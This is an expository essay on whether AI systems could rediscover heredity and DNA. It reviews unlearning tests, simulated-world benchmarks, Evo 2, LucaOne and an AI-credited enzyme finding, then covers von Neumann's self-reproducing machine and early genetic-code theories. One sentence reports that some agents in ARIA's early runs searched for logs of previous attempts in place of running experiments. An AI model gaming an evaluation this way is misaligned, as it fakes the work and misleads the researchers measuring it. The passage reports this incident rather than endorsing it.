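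Nobody carried out these proposals, so the scores show only that they were plausible. The models still had all their other knowledge of machine learning, and each problem came from researchers who had already solved it. The low rate of matches also matters less in engineering, where many methods can solve the same problem, than it would for heredity in peas, where only one molecule is the right answer. Mishra and colleagues found that the models did worst when a solution needed an analogy from a distant field. That would have been a handicap in 1953, because discovering the double helix depended on knowledge from several fields.

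Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, suggests removing a known result from a model, along with every paraphrase of it and every intermediate step and chain of reasoning that leads to it. The model would then have to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or a hidden set of tests would check its answer. Yang proposes starting with mathematics and algorithms, where this checking is automatic.

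Current methods cannot remove knowledge so thoroughly. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) trained models to forget scientific claims using one set of questions, then tested them on the same claims with other kinds of questions. In one case, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 94% to 58% on the training questions, but only from 89% to 88% on the others. Another method lowered both scores on medical claims, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65% to 47%. Making a model forget DNA would probably be harder, because what it knows about neighbouring fields would reveal facts about DNA.

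In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) nevertheless tried something close to Yang's test on 20 well-known algorithms. They used three fairly small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model not to reveal an algorithm when asked about it, then gave it programming problems that the algorithm solves efficiently. The model could run its code and had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

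| Algorithm | Purpose | Success without hints | Success with step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Finding the run of numbers with the largest total | 83–98% | 75–100% |
| Dijkstra | Finding the shortest route through a network | 9–88% | 50–100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Searching for a word in a text | 0% | 31–86% |
| Strassen | Multiplying tables of numbers quickly | 0% | 0–88% |

The ranges cover the three models. On nine of the 20 algorithms, mostly the less straightforward ones, all three models failed when they had no hints.

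Both the successes and the failures are hard to interpret. Some successes may come from memories that the unlearning failed to remove, so Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent the algorithms. Some failures may be side effects of the method. When the researchers prevented models from writing words connected with an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, success rates fell by 19 to 39%. They take this as evidence that the models depend on memory, but blocking familiar words could also disrupt otherwise correct reasoning. The models also kept their knowledge of the rest of computer science, and the testers had chosen problems that they knew to have efficient solutions.

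Invented worlds avoid the problem of memory, because their laws are not in any model's training data. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five such worlds built by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, but each follows about five rules unlike those on Earth. An AI system called Albert proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments and runs them with three to six simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules it found in its best attempt.

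OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the world of causes and effects, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in genetics, ecology or physics. Newer models did much better than those from six months earlier, so these scores will probably soon be out of date.

This is good evidence that language models can find rules nobody has written down. The scoring was generous, though, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalize wrong rules, so a model could raise its score by submitting extra guesses. Albert also kept much human knowledge, including how to design an experiment and what kinds of rule a world might have. ARIA supplied instruments that could reveal the rules, whereas Miescher and Avery first had to work out how to extract the substances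 they studied. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, so ARIA had to block access to the logs.

Real science is messier than these worlds. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive investigations in which a model proposes studies and receives the results. All but one of the 2025 models tested did worse on papers published after their training data ended. The sample is small and the cutoff dates are uncertain, so this is only weak evidence that the models depend on memory. Cui also inserted false results. When asked directly whether such a result was valid, many models did about as well as chance, and they could be even worse at spotting one during an investigation. Such a model would probably have believed Stanley's report that a virus was made of protein, as most biologists did.

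### When a machine can check its answers

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 that a machine could play Go better than people without studying any human games. It began with random moves and played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against an earlier version of AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. During its training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and it later played some of its own more often.

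AlphaGo Zero's builders gave it the rules of Go, so it could work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would produce. Every game ended in a definite win or loss. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence that a system with a perfect simulator and a reliable score does not need human examples, but much weaker evidence about problems that have neither.

Mathematics is a harder test, because the number of possible arguments is unlimited and a model normally has to learn the subject from human writing. In 2026, language models nonetheless contributed to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite three cases:

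- In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.
- In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
- In September, OpenAI reported a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, that breaks down after a finite time.

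The Jacobian conjecture shows how much checking can help. The conjecture is that if a transformation of space is built from polynomials, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, then another set of polynomials can reverse it. A counterexample may be extremely hard to find, but testing one is routine. A mathematician calculates the determinant and confirms that the transformation sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. The Navier–Stokes result needs a much longer proof, so checking it takes more work.

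These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model trained on human writing can only repeat it. A defender of Zahavy could point out that the finished proofs are deductions from known axioms. But someone or something has to propose a counterexample before anyone can verify it, and proposing one looks much like abduction. The defender's stronger point is about the choice of problem. People had posed all three questions, and Alpöge credits a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the Jacobian conjecture.

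Automatic checking is also less conclusive outside mathematics. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) that software can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the physics correctly. They also find that AI is weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. A program could likewise verify that Pauling and Corey's arithmetic led to three chains, but not whether they were right to use the weight of a dry nucleotide.

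In biology, the quality of the feedback depends on the question. Working out which amino acid each triplet codes for comes closest to a game with a score, because experiments like Nirenberg and Matthaei's give a definite answer. Avery's enzyme tests also gave a clear result, since the bacteria either changed or didn't, but critics could still attribute the change to a trace of protein. For the structure of DNA, X-ray photographs would let a system rule out many models quickly, though more than one might fit a blurred one.

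A system cannot learn directly from a laboratory result whether it has asked the right question. Biologists who studied proteins in the 1930s got many reliable results, which helped persuade them, wrongly, that genes were made of protein. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because the rules of Go define what counts as a win.

Experiments are also slow. Pneumococci grow overnight, so a laboratory that ran one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to run as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero played games. Running a thousand at a time would reduce that to about 13 years. A system looking for DNA would therefore have to learn far more from each experiment than AlphaGo Zero did from each game, and it would rely largely on what it already knew about chemistry and cells to judge which experiments were worth running.

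## AI systems that worked from biological data

Biologists have already done much of the slow laboratory work that an AI would need to discover DNA, and have stored the results in public databases. Several AI systems have worked directly from such data. None of them had to discover DNA, but some have found patterns in the data that took biologists years of experiments to establish, and one or two may have found something nobody had published.

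### Predicting the next base

Evo 2 treats DNA much as a language model treats text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained its larger version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion bases. The sequences came from bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms similar to bacteria), organisms whose cells have a nucleus (such as plants, yeast and humans), and viruses that infect bacteria.

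At each position, Evo 2 assigns a probability to each of the four possible next bases. Training adjusts the model to give the actual next base a higher probability. The training data has no labels showing where the genes are or what they do.

Researchers can test what a model trained on DNA has learned by changing a base and measuring how much less probable the sequence becomes. They calculate a sequence's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each of its bases. For example, the model might give the bases of ATG probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, for a product of 0.12. If the middle base changes to C, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, for a product of 0.012. The mutated triplet is then ten times less likely under the model.

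Brixi and colleagues made changes like this around the starts of thousands of genes, and compared different kinds of mutation inside them:

- Changes to the start codon, the triplet that marks where a protein begins, made the sequence much less probable.
- After the start codon, the size of the effect rose and fell every three bases. Changes to the third base of a triplet mattered least, as one would expect, because they often leave the amino acid the same.
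- There was another sensitive stretch just before the gene, where the ribosome attaches.
- Within genes, mutations that shifted the reading frame or introduced an early stop had much larger effects than swapping a triplet for another with the same meaning.

Evo 2 had learned the grouping of DNA bases into threes, which Crick and colleagues inferred from crosses between mutant viruses. Genes leave a strong statistical trace of this grouping. Three of the 64 triplets are stop signals, so a random sequence would contain one about every 21 triplets on average. The chance that 300 random triplets in a row contain no stop is (61/64)³⁰⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. Many real genes are at least that long, so a system that only counted triplets could detect that three of them were missing from long stretches of DNA, but only if it started counting from the right base.

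Evo 2 also distinguished between versions of the genetic code. Most organisms use TAA, TAG and TGA as stops. Mycoplasmas, a group of small bacteria, use only the first two, and some ciliates (single-celled organisms with hair-like projections) use only TGA. The model responded differently to early stops in each group, though for the ciliates it needed 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding sequence to do so correctly. It may have recognized the kind of organism from the context rather than worked out the code from scratch.

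It is less clear how much Evo 2 learned about what the triplets mean. It penalized mutations that change an amino acid more than those that don't, but the ones that don't are mostly at the third position, so a model that had learned only that third bases matter less would show some of the same difference. Evo 2 can't have learned that TTT stands for phenylalanine, because its data contain no amino acids. At most, it could learn which triplets are interchangeable.

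### Looking inside the model

To find out what else Evo 2 had learned, its developers at the Arc Institute, a research organization, worked with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents Evo 2's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They then compared the places in a genome where each feature became active with what biologists already knew about those places.

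Some features matched the boundaries between introns, which the cell cuts out of the RNA copy of a gene before making protein, and exons, which it keeps. Others matched sites where proteins attach to control a gene, or parts of the DNA that encode particular structures in a folded protein. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* also describes early attempts to use such features to steer the DNA that the model generates.

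One feature seemed to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. It worked cleanly in some, but in others it was noisy or responded to the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2 to find prophages. The feature does detect prophages, but less reliably than a few good examples might suggest.

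The developers' claims have become a little more careful. The preprint says that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the version that *Nature* published in 2026, says that it "learns representations associated with biological features". The second wording seems better, because people, not the model, recognized an intron boundary as an intron boundary. If a feature responded to something that biologists had never described, the developers would have had nothing to match it with.

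### What the sequences give away

Evo 2 started much closer to the answer than any of the people who discovered DNA. Its data came as strings of four letters in reading order, which reveals that heredity works through a linear text. The data represented no other substance, so there was no need to identify which molecule holds the text.

Producing those strings took more than a century of other people's work. Miescher extracted nuclein in 1869, and Frederick Sanger published the first widely used method of sequencing DNA in 1977. Sanger's method copies DNA with an enzyme and stops the copying at known bases, so devising it required knowing a good deal about how DNA is built and copied. Brixi and colleagues also weighted the first stage of training towards the regions around genes. The training data had no labels, but whoever chose those regions had to know roughly where the genes were.

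A system given the sequences without any explanation could learn more from them than that bases are read in threes. Genes can lie on either strand of the double helix, but a database normally stores only one strand. A gene on the other strand appears backwards, with each base replaced by its partner, so ATGGCC becomes GGCCAT. A system that noticed how often common sequences appear in this altered form could infer that A pairs with T and G with C, and that there is a second sequence running in the opposite direction. It could not learn from the sequences that the molecule is a helix or that its backbone contains sugar and phosphate.

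Evo 2's developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect organisms with a cell nucleus, including humans, from its training data. The model was then very poor at predicting their sequences, and its probabilities did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins from human viruses work. Yet these viruses use the same genetic code as the cells they infect, and their proteins obey the same chemistry. This suggests that Evo 2 had mostly learned which sequences tend to survive in the groups in its training data, and much less about why a protein works.

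### Linking a gene to its protein

A model trained only on DNA sequences can't connect a triplet with an amino acid, but one also trained on protein sequences might. Alibaba Cloud's LucaOne was trained on 1.2 billion nucleic acid sequences and 600 million protein sequences, according to the Chinese news report *阿里云生物基础大模型登上Nature子刊,可挖掘核酸、蛋白质之间的内在联系* from Huanqiu. The sequences came from 169,861 species.

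The developers tested whether LucaOne could tell if a given piece of DNA encodes a given protein, after giving it a few examples with the right answers. Huanqiu reports that it did better than earlier biological models on this test and seven others. In a summary on the conference page *Luca*, the developers say that LucaOne "shows an understanding of key biological principles", including the translation of DNA into protein.

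"Understanding" may be too strong a word. Judging whether a gene and a protein match is easier than writing out the protein for a new gene, and a model could do well on average while getting some triplets wrong. A stricter test would change one triplet at a time. A model that knew the code should still accept the pair when GAA becomes GAG, since both code for glutamic acid, but reject it when GAA becomes GAC, which codes for aspartic acid.

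LucaOne also had more help than Evo 2. Its developers added labels for basic biological properties and trained it on eight tasks that used labels as well as raw sequences. The examples in the translation test then revealed that DNA and proteins correspond.

The genetic code is one of the easiest parts of the discovery for a system that has already matched genes with their proteins. If the DNA reads ATG TTT GAA and the protein begins with methionine, phenylalanine and glutamic acid, the system can match each triplet to its amino acid in order. A few dozen genes would probably fill in nearly the whole table, provided that they had no introns to confuse the matching. Historically, this part needed the most experiments, and it took Nirenberg's group years in the 1960s because nobody could yet read a gene's sequence.

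### Programs that retraced known discoveries

Researchers were trying to automate discovery in chemistry and biology long before models like Evo 2 existed. DENDRAL, which began at Stanford in the 1960s, worked out the structures of molecules from data such as the weights of their fragments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) concludes from DENDRAL that intelligence depends on extensive knowledge of a particular field as well as general methods of inference.

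In 1988 Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon described KEKADA, a program that modelled how Hans Krebs discovered the urea cycle, the series of reactions by which the liver turns toxic ammonia into urea. Krebs had been testing substances on slices of liver and found, to his surprise, that adding the amino acid ornithine together with ammonia greatly increased the production of urea. KEKADA proposed experiments and predicted their results, and its user then supplied the actual results. When a result was surprising, explaining it became the program's new goal. This led the program through much the same steps as Krebs.

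Peter Karp's program HYPGENE, from around the end of the 1980s, dealt with the genes that bacteria use to make the amino acid tryptophan. A companion program used the current theory to predict the result of an experiment. If the prediction was wrong, HYPGENE worked backwards from the difference and changed either the theory or the assumed starting conditions until the prediction matched the result. Karp tested it on the history of attenuation, a mechanism by which the cell stops copying these genes into RNA partway through.

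Both programs could generate only hypotheses that fitted the terms their designers had supplied, and the designers already knew what had been discovered. The programs are therefore better evidence about which reasoning steps a computer can perform than about whether it could have made the original discovery.

King's group built Adam, a robot scientist, to study yeast. Adam used formal logic to represent what biologists knew about yeast and its own competing hypotheses about what particular genes do. For instance, if a gene codes for an enzyme that yeast needs to produce some nutrient, then yeast without the gene should grow poorly until someone adds the nutrient. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between its hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis.

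King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such a cycle, though he led the project and so isn't a neutral judge. Adam went further than KEKADA and HYPGENE by finding things its designers didn't know, but it was still filling gaps in a framework of genes and enzymes that people had built.

People given similar help don't always succeed either. In a study published in 1993, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar taught students some basic molecular biology, then had them try to rediscover how some genes control others by running experiments in a simulated laboratory. The students first looked for a gene that switches other genes on, because they had learned about that kind of control. But the controlling genes in the simulated bacteria kept other genes switched off, as they did in the real bacteria that François Jacob and Jacques Monod had studied.

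All the students got results that didn't fit. Those who kept looking for evidence of activation failed to find the answer, while those who made it their goal to explain the odd results did much better. In a second study, Dunbar changed the simulation so that students could find the activation they were looking for, and more of them then discovered inhibition.

The students all had the same facts and instruments, so the difference came from their goals. KEKADA avoided the problem because Kulkarni and Simon gave it a rule to pursue surprises. Biologists in the 1930s had no such rule, and few followed up Griffith's surprising result.

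### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of agents based on the company's Gemini models. The agents generate, debate and rank hypotheses, and refine the best ones. One of Google's examples came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose group had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria.

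Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands are pieces of DNA that can make their own protein shell but not the tail that a virus uses to get its DNA into a bacterium. A given tail fits only some kinds of bacteria, so it was puzzling that nearly identical islands occurred in several species. Penadés's group had found that the islands can use tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts. The group had not yet published this when it asked the co-scientist to explain the puzzle. Within about two days, the system returned a ranked list of hypotheses with essentially the same explanation at the top.

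How impressive this is depends on what the system already had:

- **What it had been told.** Penadés's group gave it the question, some background and earlier papers. One of these, from 2023, had already reported that the islands steal tails from viruses.
- **What it added.** It proposed that the islands use tails from a wide range of viruses, and that this explains why they appear in so many species.
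- **What had been tested in a laboratory.** Penadés's group had already done the experiments that supported this explanation. The system didn't choose or perform them.

Critics reasonably pointed to the 2023 paper. If an island needs a borrowed tail, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter, then borrowing several kinds of tail would naturally explain why the island appears in several species. Penadés himself told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had been published in different places and that the system put them together.

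Connecting existing findings can still be a discovery. King describes how Don Swanson, in 1986, connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome. The co-scientist did something similar, but the findings it connected were more closely related and it had already been given the question. The equivalent for DNA would be to give a system Griffith's and Alloway's results and a paper showing that the active extract contains DNA, then ask what the DNA might be doing there.

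The case is better evidence about rediscovery than most because the unpublished experiments gave an independent check on the answer. But it is only one case, and Google chose to publicize it. Knowing how often the system gets such questions right would require seeing its top answers to many unpublished problems, including those it got wrong.

### Claude and the repeated DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new life sciences laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits its AI model with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The finding concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use them as tools, and some bacteria use them in their defences against viruses.

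In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that they hoped a language model could go through billions of sequences and notice something unexpected. They explain that an ordinary program can sort that many sequences, but only by features chosen in advance, and that a person can notice something unexpected but can't read that many.

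About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, narrowing more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidates and then picking 20 for detailed reports. A supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text. According to Smartmania's Czech report *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the agent called the region "spectacular" and said it could see an array of repeats, possibly like CRISPR. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared them with known systems.

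The same three questions apply here:

- **What the agents had been told.** Their instructions were to look for new reverse transcriptase systems, with undescribed neighbouring genes as a lead. Smartmania reports that the instructions did not mention repeats. The agents also had a huge protein database and whatever the model knew of biology.
- **What they added.** The enzyme itself was not new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described it in one virus, along with the non-coding DNA beside it. Claude's contribution was to recognize the repeats in that DNA, connect them with a neighbouring gene and propose that all three form a system, which Anthropic calls ART.
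- **What was tested in a laboratory.** Human scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

Measurements that other researchers had already published support the idea that the array matters. Its short RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from one virus's DNA 15 minutes after infection. But the array only partly resembles CRISPR. The gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 bases long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing. Dario Amodei called the finding "preliminary" in remarks to the UN Security Council but said it might lead to a new way of editing genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

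Unlike many of Dunbar's students, the agent changed its goal when it found something unexpected. It was looking for neighbouring genes, found repeated DNA and set out to explain that instead. Yoon and colleagues trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But the repeats also looked promising because the agent could draw on existing knowledge of CRISPR. In 1987, Japanese researchers reported CRISPR repeats beside a bacterial gene but could not say what they were for. Claude could immediately treat a similar pattern as a clue because biologists had spent the following decades working out what the repeats do.

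#### The Copenhagen group's claim

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery by itself. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

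Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. If that is right, Mestre's drafts could not have reached the agents through those conversations, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

The dispute over priority is separate from the dispute over leakage, a problem that also affects vintage models. Mestre could well have been first whether or not Claude copied anything.

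The close match between the two findings is weak evidence of leakage, because the repeats are in public sequences and anyone who examined the right region would find the same ones. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that more than one group was in a position to make such a discovery. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence of leakage, as would an arbitrary choice that two groups would be unlikely to make separately, such as the same unusual way of dividing the array into units.

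The agents' transcripts provide some evidence for Anthropic's side, because they show the agent noticing the repeats after it had loaded the DNA. They can't rule out that something in the model's training made it more likely to look there or to find the region interesting. Testers could test for this by asking the same model about this group of enzymes, without showing it any DNA, and seeing whether it mentions repeats. Anthropic could also rerun the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts, although an older model might fail only because it was weaker.

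## What can be deduced about heredity without examining a cell

The Claude agents that found the repeats started from DNA sequences that biologists had already collected. One could instead start by asking what any hereditary material would have to do. Several people tried this before 1953, and the mathematician John von Neumann got furthest, in a September 1948 talk about machines that reproduce themselves.

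### A machine that builds itself

Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, began by explaining why this is puzzling. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry out the description. One would therefore expect each machine to be more complicated than anything it can build, so that a line of machines would get simpler with every generation.

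A further problem is that if the description is part of the machine, a full description of the machine must include a description of the description, which must include another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution built on work by Alan Turing, who had shown in 1936 that a single computing machine can imitate any other if it has a description of the other machine on a tape. Turing's machines only print symbols. Von Neumann imagined machines that build things, in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple part float around in large numbers. His machine has four components:

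- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which sets the constructor and the copier to work in the right order
- a description of the other three components, which is made from the same floating parts and works like a punched tape

It reproduces in three steps:

1. The constructor follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has a slot for a description, but the slot is empty.
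2. The copier duplicates the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate in the slot and releases the new machine, which is now exactly like the old one.

The machine uses the same description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. This removes the regress because the description covers only the other three components, not itself. The copier can duplicate a tape of any length without interpreting it.

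In this design, the machine must both follow its description and copy it. If it only followed the description, its offspring would have no copy and could not reproduce, and if it only copied the description, it would produce nothing but tapes. One description is enough for both uses. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, discuss a version with two and note that the second is not logically necessary.

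In a manuscript he worked on in 1952 and 1953, von Neumann discussed why the machine can't skip the description and copy itself directly. To find out how a working machine is put together, the copier would have to probe its parts, and the probing might set them off and change the machine being copied. A description on tape avoids this problem because the tape doesn't change when the copier reads it.

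The design also allows heritable change. Suppose the tape describes the machine and a red lamp that plays no part in reproduction. If an accident changes "red" to "green" on the tape, the next machine will have a green lamp and a tape that specifies one, so all its descendants will have green lamps too. If somebody paints the lamp green, the offspring will still have red ones, because the constructor works from the tape. Von Neumann expected most random changes to the tape to be lethal, since they would usually damage something the machine needs to reproduce. A change to an extra product like the lamp would be harmless and would be passed on.

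### How well the machine matches a cell

Each component has a rough counterpart in living cells:

| Von Neumann's machine | The cell |
|---|---|
| Description | DNA |
| Constructor | The enzymes that copy genes into RNA, and the ribosomes that make proteins from it |
| Copier | The enzymes that duplicate DNA before the cell divides |
| Controller | The proteins that control when the cell copies its DNA and when it divides |
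| Extra product | Proteins the cell doesn't need for reproducing, such as some pigments |

Von Neumann gave his talk more than four years before Watson and Crick found the double helix, and about eight years before Arthur Kornberg's group reported an enzyme that copies DNA. Biologists identified messenger RNA only in 1961. Von Neumann's argument doesn't imply two strands or paired bases, because his copier could work in any way as long as the duplicate matched the original. Istrail and Marcus are therefore too generous when they credit him with proving the structure of DNA's copying mechanism five years before Watson and Crick.

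A cell also resembles von Neumann's machine less closely than the table suggests. The machine builds a new machine and then inserts a copy of the tape. A cell grows, copies its DNA and splits in two, so each new cell inherits working ribosomes as well as the instructions for making more. Von Neumann's tape also describes the whole machine, whereas he thought a natural gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues". He was broadly right, since DNA specifies proteins and helps determine when cells make them, but no stretch of it describes the shape of a leg.

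Von Neumann showed that a machine with these components could reproduce and evolve, but not that everything that reproduces must have them. Crystals grow by repeating their own structure and have no description. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he knew that there were simpler ways to replicate and was looking for what evolution by inherited variation requires. His design may include more than even that requires. A chain molecule that serves directly as the template for its own copy can pass on changes in its sequence without a constructor. The case for a separate description is stronger for an organism like a pea plant, which would be extremely hard to copy part by part.

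### Earlier specifications

Other scientists had worked out parts of the specification before von Neumann, with more help from biology. In the early 1920s Hermann Muller, a fruit fly geneticist, reasoned that hereditary material must be able to copy itself, to change, and to remain stable once changed. *101 years ago* (Haber, 2023) adds that Muller predicted scientists would learn about this material by studying bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Avery's work on pneumococci and the Hershey–Chase experiment later proved him right.

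In 1927, at a congress in Leningrad, the Russian biologist Nikolai Koltsov proposed that a chromosome contains one giant molecule with two mirror-image strands, that each strand is the template for a new one, and that each gene is a segment of the molecule. This summary comes from the science historian Valery Soifer, whom BBVA OpenMind quotes. It may make Koltsov's idea sound closer to the double helix than it was, because it uses "semi-conservative", a term biologists adopted only in the 1950s for copying in which each new molecule keeps one of the old strands.

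Koltsov relied on what biologists already knew, that chromosomes carry the genes and that the genes lie in a line. He also extended the principle that every cell comes from another cell, arguing that every hereditary molecule comes from another hereditary molecule. The proposal was bold because it required a molecule larger than any then known. His main mistake was to expect the molecule to be a protein. Everything he said about copying and segments was compatible with either protein or DNA, so he could not have discovered the mistake from that reasoning.

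Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, approached heredity through a problem in physics in lectures he gave in Dublin in February 1943 and published in 1944 as *What Is Life?* Cobb's *Genes Before DNA* describes his argument. Schrödinger estimated that a gene might contain only about 1,000 atoms. The physical laws he had in mind are statistical, so they describe large numbers of atoms reliably but small groups much less well. One would expect such a tiny object to keep changing, yet members of the Habsburg family had inherited the same protruding lower jaw for centuries.

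He found an answer in a 1935 paper by Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Karl Zimmer and Max Delbrück. They had used X-rays to cause mutations and tried to work out the size of a gene from how often it was hit. They concluded that a gene is a unit about as big as a molecule, and that a mutation alters one of its chemical bonds. Strong bonds would explain why genes rarely change.

An ordinary crystal is also stable, but it repeats the same small pattern and so can store very little information. Schrödinger proposed that the gene is an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose units don't repeat. He thought that chromosomes contain a "code-script" for the organism's whole development, and he calculated how much variety a short script would allow. With an alphabet of five letters, there are

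5 + 5² + 5³ + … + 5²⁵ = 372,529,029,846,191,405

different words of up to 25 letters, far more than the number of kinds of molecule in any organism.

Schrödinger was right that the hereditary material is a stable structure with a non-repeating order, and that the order works as a code. He was wrong to expect that studying it would reveal new laws of physics. Cobb also notes that Schrödinger didn't think each part of the gene corresponded to a particular biochemical process, whereas each triplet in the real code does.

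Schrödinger made a deeper mistake when he claimed that chromosomes are "law-code and executive power" in one, both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. In a 1994 interview for Web of Stories, Sydney Brenner contrasted this claim with von Neumann's argument. Chromosomes contain a description of the equipment that carries out the plan, but not the equipment itself. A chromosome alone in a dish of nutrients would do nothing. Von Neumann had less biology to work with than Schrödinger, but he got this right because he had to specify what read the instruction tape in his self-reproducing machine.

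These ideas seem to have had little direct effect on research. Watson, Crick and Wilkins all said *What Is Life?* had inspired them, but Cobb found that none of the papers that led to the genetic code cited it. Brenner thought neither Turing nor von Neumann had directly influenced molecular biology.

### Two codes that gave the right number

After the discovery of the double helix, the physicist George Gamow asked how a sequence of DNA's four bases could specify a sequence built from 20 kinds of amino acid. According to Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, earlier hypotheses about how cells make proteins gave nucleotides no systematic role. They credit Gamow with turning a question about chemistry into one about codes, which brought in mathematicians and cryptographers.

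Gamow's own code, published in 1954, depended on the shape of the double helix. He supposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped hollows between the bases. Four bases surround each hollow. Two of them are partners on opposite strands, so they must be A with T or G with C, which gives two possibilities if it doesn't matter which way round they are. The other two can be any bases. If their order doesn't matter either, there are ten combinations: four with two identical bases and six with different ones. The number of kinds of hollow is therefore

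2 × 10 = 20,

which is the number of amino acids.

Gamow's scheme failed because neighbouring hollows share bases. In any triplet code that overlaps like this, four base pairs in a row determine two neighbouring amino acids. There are only 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four, whereas 20 amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 neighbouring pairs, so at least 144 of those pairs should never occur in a protein. The protein sequences chemists had worked out showed few such restrictions, if any. In 1957 Brenner demonstrated that all overlapping triplet codes were impossible, according to the Dan David Prize's *Sydney Brenner (1927 – 2019)*.

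A different difficulty arises if the code doesn't overlap, because nothing in the chain works like a comma to show where one triplet ends and the next begins. GACCUGCUA could be read as GAC CUG CUA, but starting one base later gives ACC UGC, and starting two bases later gives CCU GCU. Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) tried to solve this problem in *Comma-less Codes*.

They considered two ways for a cell to stay in step. It could begin at one end of the chain and fill each position in order. Or the code could be such that only the correct reading made sense. They had no evidence for or against the first possibility, so they explored the second. They assumed that some triplets stand for an amino acid while others are nonsense, that amino acids can follow one another in any order, and that a reader who is out of step will find only nonsense. They then asked how many triplets could have a meaning:

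1. There are 64 triplets.
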